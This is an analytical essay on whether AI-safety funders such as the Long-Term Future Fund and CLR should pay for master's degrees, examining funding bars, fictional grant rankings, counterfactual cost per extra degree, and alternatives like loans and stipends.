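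Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, opposes the policy "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). He would prefer a global pause in AI development, but sees safety staff at the companies as insurance in case governments cannot agree on one. He wants the more careful companies to be ahead and to have good alignment teams, so that they could use their lead for safety research before less careful rivals caught up. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that people need "a damn good reason" to go on building something that might kill everyone, and that quitting a major laboratory while raising the alarm works.

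A funder has to take a position on this before it can count its successes. Suppose a third of the extra safety careers in the invented example were at frontier laboratories. A funder persuaded by Alexander could keep the benefit at 1.5 units. One persuaded by Bengio might give those careers no value, which would cut the benefit to 1.0. If a capabilities career did 10 units of harm, the grant would then fail.

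## Whether a safety funder should pay tuition

A master's grant can be a poor use of money even if it does no harm, because paying one person's fees leaves the fund with less for other applicants. The LTFF accepted 37.4% of the applications it received from January 2022 to April 2023, but only 19.3% (159 of 825) in the next eleven months. Excluding desk rejections, which are applications that managers turned down without a full evaluation, the rate still fell from 50% to 23.7%, so an increase in hopeless applications does not explain the drop. These rates cover every kind of project, and the rate for degree funding may have been higher or lower.

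### How the fund chose

One fund manager handled each application, weighed its benefits and drawbacks against its cost, and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average passed the funding bar. The bar was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5 until July 2023, and had reached 2.9 by August 2023. It rose because the fund was short of money while applications were increasing. Bergal and colleagues estimate that the 2022 rise alone would have ruled out 28% of the grants made earlier that year. According to Zhang and colleagues, the bar peaked around September 2023 and had returned to roughly its early 2023 level by the time of their report.

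The scores are only a rough measure of value, because managers were mostly judging whether an application would reach the bar for funding and scored less carefully when the answer was obvious. They also leaned towards funding a project when one manager was very excited and the others were neutral, because they thought one person's enthusiasm was a better sign of a rare big success than consensus was. This probably disadvantages ordinary master's applications, which every manager may mildly favour without being excited about them.

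When the Long-Term Future Fund advertised for a new chair in 2023, it said its managers still disagreed about, among other things, the value of funding independent research and upskilling compared with funding established organisations and programmes.

### Where master's degrees ranked

In August 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund showed donors what it would fund with different amounts of money. Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, ranked the previous six months' applications by average score and worked out how far down the list each budget would reach. He and Linchuan Zhang then picked applications at random from each band, and Zhang changed and combined them to make fictional grants. The table gives some of the examples closest to education.

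| Budget for six months | Funding bar | Fictional grant |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | Four months for a physics PhD student to move into AI safety, $7,500 |
| $5 million | 2.5 | Nine months for a recent machine learning master's graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher, $75,000 |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A year for a computer science PhD graduate whose earlier upskilling grant had produced little, $85,000 |
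| $10 million | Below 2.0 | Master's in philosophy, $12,000 |
| $10 million | Below 2.0 | Master's in conflict and security, with a focus on AI and geopolitics, $75,000 |

Both master's degrees were in the lowest band, which the fund would have funded only if it had set its bar lower than ever before. Zhang thought that a typical request from a bright recent graduate to study or do research independently would score between 2.0 and 2.5, which is higher than either degree. The philosophy degree was also cheap, which suggests that price was not the reason for its low ranking.

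Yet the fund made the $115,000 NYU grant that same month, and Mukobi's $40,680 grant for Stanford began in September, when the bar was at its highest. Both grants probably needed an average of about 2.9. The other two known master's grants, Alexandru's and Jayasekera's, date from the years when 2.0 was enough.

One explanation is that the applicant matters more than the type of grant. The managers funded Mukobi even though they doubted the value of master's degrees in general, which supports this explanation. Zhang and Parikh also warned that their fictional grants included little information about the applicants, although an applicant's ability and fit with the project heavily influenced real decisions. The other explanation is that the subject matters. Neither fictional degree was in machine learning, and a fund worried mainly about AI had obvious reasons to prefer computer science to philosophy.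 Two fictional degrees and two real ones are too few to separate these explanations. The exercise is therefore weak evidence against paying for a machine learning master's, though it suggests that an interest in catastrophic risk and a place at a good university were not enough.

A later set of fictional grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, all close to the fund's bar for funding, included two doctorates and no master's degrees. One grant offered $175,000 for three years of work on predicting the behaviour of AI systems. The managers were evidently willing to consider long and expensive degrees when the student had a definite research project.

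### The case for paying

Supporters of tuition grants have to show that some able people cannot afford the degree, that nobody else will pay for it, and that the degree changes what they go on to do.

People who struggled to pay are easy to find. In *Empowering AI Governance*, his funding request on Manifund, Mukobi wrote that Stanford's need-based aid had covered all his undergraduate tuition, but that graduate students could get only loans. He had asked about research assistantships, which usually went to top PhD students, and had applied unsuccessfully to assist on ten courses. Foreign students can have even fewer options. The LTFF gave Kristaps Zilgalvis, a biology undergraduate based in Belgium, $250,000 for four years in San Diego, about 12% of what the fund distributed in that round. Asya Bergal, who approved the grant, noted that international students find it very hard to get support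 for American degrees.

A critic can reply that people with these prospects can borrow. Parikh defended the fund's large stipends by pointing out that some grantees could earn more than $400,000 a year at AI laboratories. Someone who can expect even a fraction of that can repay a loan for a master's degree, so they are only short of cash now. But lenders will not always lend against future earnings, and a graduate with large debts has more reason to take the industry job.

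The claim that nobody else will pay is harder to defend. By 2024 Stanford had a fellowship for master's students in engineering who had needed substantial aid as undergraduates, a description that closely fits Mukobi. Stanford Engineering's *Applying for Dean’s Office Financial Support* promised at least 40 awards, each worth about half of a full fellowship. Mukobi told donors in 2023 that he had looked for university money and found none, so the fellowship may have been closed to him or too competitive. Even so, a funder should ask applicants which awards they have tried for. Applicants can also find other money while they wait for a decision. One biosecurity researcher asked the LTFF for a year's stipend but found most of it elsewhere during the evaluation, and the fund paid the remaining $17,000.

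The most important part of the case is whether the degree changes what people do, and Bergal gave the fullest argument that it does. In the December 2021 report, written with colleagues, she guessed that a good American or British university increases a person's future impact by helping their career and keeping them near others who work on the long-term future. She thought this effect was larger at better universities, those close to a hub for such work, and those where many students take the subject seriously. She relied partly on a website that ranked San Diego tenth in the world for biological sciences. This ranking is weak support for spending a quarter of a million dollars, because it measures a department's reputation, not how many others on campus care about catastrophic risks. Stanford, where Mukobi had built up a group of more than 100 active members, fits her argument better.

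Zilgalvis had told the fund that without its help he would either work for a few years to save for the degree or take out a substantial loan. He planned to go to university either way, so the grant mainly let him start earlier or avoid debt. That may have been valuable, but much less so than enabling a career in biosecurity that would not otherwise have happened.

Bergal's worry about feigned interest applied specifically to undergraduate degrees. Zilgalvis had a good reference from a biosecurity researcher he had worked with, which is some protection against this. A master's applicant usually has a longer record to check, and has less to gain by pretending because the grant lasts only one year.

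The LTFF screened for commitment by expecting people who wanted career support to show a strong interest in a priority area. However, the more convincingly an applicant does that, the more likely they are to work on safety anyway. The degree can then do less to change their intentions, though it can still change what they are able to do. The case for paying tuition is therefore stronger for a career changer like Alexandru, who needed new skills, than for someone like Mukobi, who had already taken six graduate-level courses. Mukobi expected to transfer so many credits from his first degree that he could spend most of his academic time on research, so the fund was paying university prices largely for a year of research.

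### What each additional student costs

A funder that wants to cause more people to take the degree should not count those who would have taken it regardless. The cost of each extra degree is

**size of the grant ÷ (1 − chance that the applicant would have enrolled anyway)**

If 40% of recipients would have enrolled anyway, ten grants of $40,000 cost $400,000 and lead to six extra degrees, so each extra degree costs about $66,700. The table also shows the cost per extra degree for grants the size of the NYU student's.

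| Chance of enrolling anyway | Cost per extra degree, $40,000 grant | Cost per extra degree, $115,000 grant |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $40,000 | $115,000 |
| 20% | $50,000 | $143,750 |
| 40% | $66,700 | $191,700 |
| 60% | $100,000 | $287,500 |
| 80% | $200,000 | $575,000 |

Mukobi probably belongs near the bottom of the table. He told donors that he planned to complete the degree but had "to find some way to pay for it".

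An extra degree also won't always produce an extra safety researcher. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example about capabilities work, that the degree raises a person's chance of a safety career by 15 percentage points. At $66,700 per extra degree, each extra safety career then costs about $444,000. The LTFF could have used that money to fund a researcher who only just deserved funding for about 4.4 years. Tuition is the better purchase only if the extra career produces more value than those 4.4 years of work, before allowing for any harm from capabilities work. A long career easily could, but most of its value would come years later.

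For students who would have enrolled anyway, a grant mainly buys time, and the price per hour varies enormously. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that works to prevent suffering on an enormous scale, publishes estimates for two of its grantees in *CLR Fund*. A first grant of $36,081 to Anthony DiGiovanni, a PhD student in statistics, freed him from teaching for about 15 hours a week over 15 weeks, or about $160 an hour. Rory Svarc, who was taking an economics master's in London, expected $28,528 to free about 45 hours a week, because he would otherwise have needed a full-time job. Over a 40-week year, that would be about $16 an hour. CLR's managers suspected that he would save fewer hours, but even at twice the price the time would be cheap. Svarc also could not get a student loan, because this was his second graduate degree.

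Some of the work that a grant would replace can be useful to the student. When David Reber, a PhD student at Columbia, asked the LTFF to buy him out of teaching, the managers refused, partly because they thought teaching was useful to him at that stage. They instead gave him $20,000 to save time in other ways.

The weak point in all these calculations is the chance that an applicant would enroll without the grant. The funder learns this mainly from the applicant, who has a reason to understate it. A funder could get a better estimate by asking everyone it turned down for tuition whether they took the degree anyway, and comparing people just below the funding bar with people just above it. The LTFF's scores were most precise in that range, so the two groups should have been fairly similar. But the LTFF is known to have made only four master's grants, so it would have to pool its records with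 other funders' to learn much.

### Other ways to pay

The simplest way for a funder to save money is to pay only part of the fees. Mukobi's minimum request on Manifund was $20,000, about half of what the LTFF gave him. Half the money might well have been enough to get him to Stanford, although he would have had to borrow or work for the rest, and might have published less. But smaller grants might persuade fewer people to take a degree. If halving the grant also halves the number of extra degrees, each extra degree costs the funder the same.

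A funder could also lend the fees and cancel the debt of graduates who go into safety work. In the invented example, 45% of the students would end up in a safety career and the rest would repay, so a $40,000 loan would cost the funder $18,000 on average, before defaults and administration. People who had feigned an interest in safety would gain little, and graduates would have a reason to prefer safety jobs when industry made them offers. But the funder would have to decide which jobs counted, including whether safety jobs at frontier laboratories did, and collect money from people in several countries, some of whom had tried and failed to find safety work. With an ordinary loan, the funder wouldn't have to judge which jobs counted, but graduates would lose the incentive to choose safety work.

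Thesis support costs less than most of the known master's grants and can change what a student researches. But it rarely leads someone to take a degree they would not otherwise have taken, and it does not help people who cannot afford to enrol.

Stipends for independent study reach those people without paying a university, but they have caused legal problems. In 2021 Peter Hartree, who had worked for 80,000 Hours, asked for $60,000 for six months of independent study and some special projects. The LTFF passed the grant to a private donor. Oliver Habryka explained that "independent study" is "sometimes hard to prove public benefit for", and a charity has to spend its money for the public's benefit. With a university course, the charity can point to a syllabus and an institution. That advantage had shrunk by 2023. The fund was by then openly making many self-study grants, and its lawyers had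 added a note to the payout report describing upskilling as part of the fund's charitable purpose.

### Who pays for graduate study now

The LTFF has closed, but applicants can turn to its successor, which dates from August 2026, according to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*. The new fund supports "training for researchers or practitioners", according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. All four of the LTFF's known master's grants would fall within the new fund's usual range of $10,000 to $150,000. EA Funds has no public rule for or against funding degrees.

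But the new fund's priorities make it unlikely to pay tuition. When EA Funds launched it, EA Funds argued that the field already had plenty of fellowships, courses and upskilling grants, and too few organisations to employ the people they trained. It gave a PhD as an example of the safer option people might have to choose if they couldn't get project funding in time. The fund started with about $1 million, so one grant the size of the NYU student's would have used more than a tenth of its money.

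Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has been much more open to funding degrees. The first example of a suitable applicant in its *Career development and transition funding* was a final-year undergraduate who wanted a master's or PhD in machine learning to do technical research on AI risk. Granted AI's *1,000+ Opportunities*, a directory of grants, still listed the programme in 2026 and included graduate study among the activities it covers. A directory can be out of date, so applicants would need to check the terms with the funder.

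Coefficient Giving inherited rules that deal with some of the waste described above. Open Philanthropy's *Educational Scholarship Guidelines* normally require students who finish or leave early to return a share of the money, as far as their university allows. All recipients must report any other award above $1,000 for the same costs, and usually cannot keep both. These rules stop two funders from paying the same costs, but a funder cannot use them to identify students who would have paid for the degree themselves.

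CLR has relied on funding degrees more than the LTFF did. Its list of 46 grants includes six to named people for master's degrees. The most recent paid Sylvester Kollin £39,180 in August 2024 for tuition and living costs on an MSc in philosophy of science at the London School of Economics. Two of the degrees were in computing. Timothy Chan received $85,144 for a conversion degree, which teaches computer science to graduates of other subjects, and Johannes Treutlein received $144,579 in three payments for a master's at the University of Toronto. CLR's only three grants since the end of 2024 were all for research, but three grants are too few to tell whether its policy has changed.

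CLR often knew these students well. Treutlein had worked there, as had Tobias Pulver, whose master's in Zurich it also funded. Chan and Kollin had received smaller grants before their degrees. A funder that has known an applicant for years is less likely to be fooled by feigned interest than one that relies on an interview. But funding acquaintances also favours people who already have connections, whereas the LTFF took applications from strangers.

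Other money may soon be available. The Long-Term Future Fund is sending up to three quarters of its remaining balance mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new system in which several donors share applications and evaluators. Its first round is expected to give away $15 million to $25 million, and individuals can apply. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that fortunes made in AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to philanthropy. If even a small part of that goes to AI safety, funders could afford grants that the LTFF ranked in its lowest band. But a student turned down by one funder would also be more likely to find another, so each grant would be less likely to determine whether a student takes the degree.
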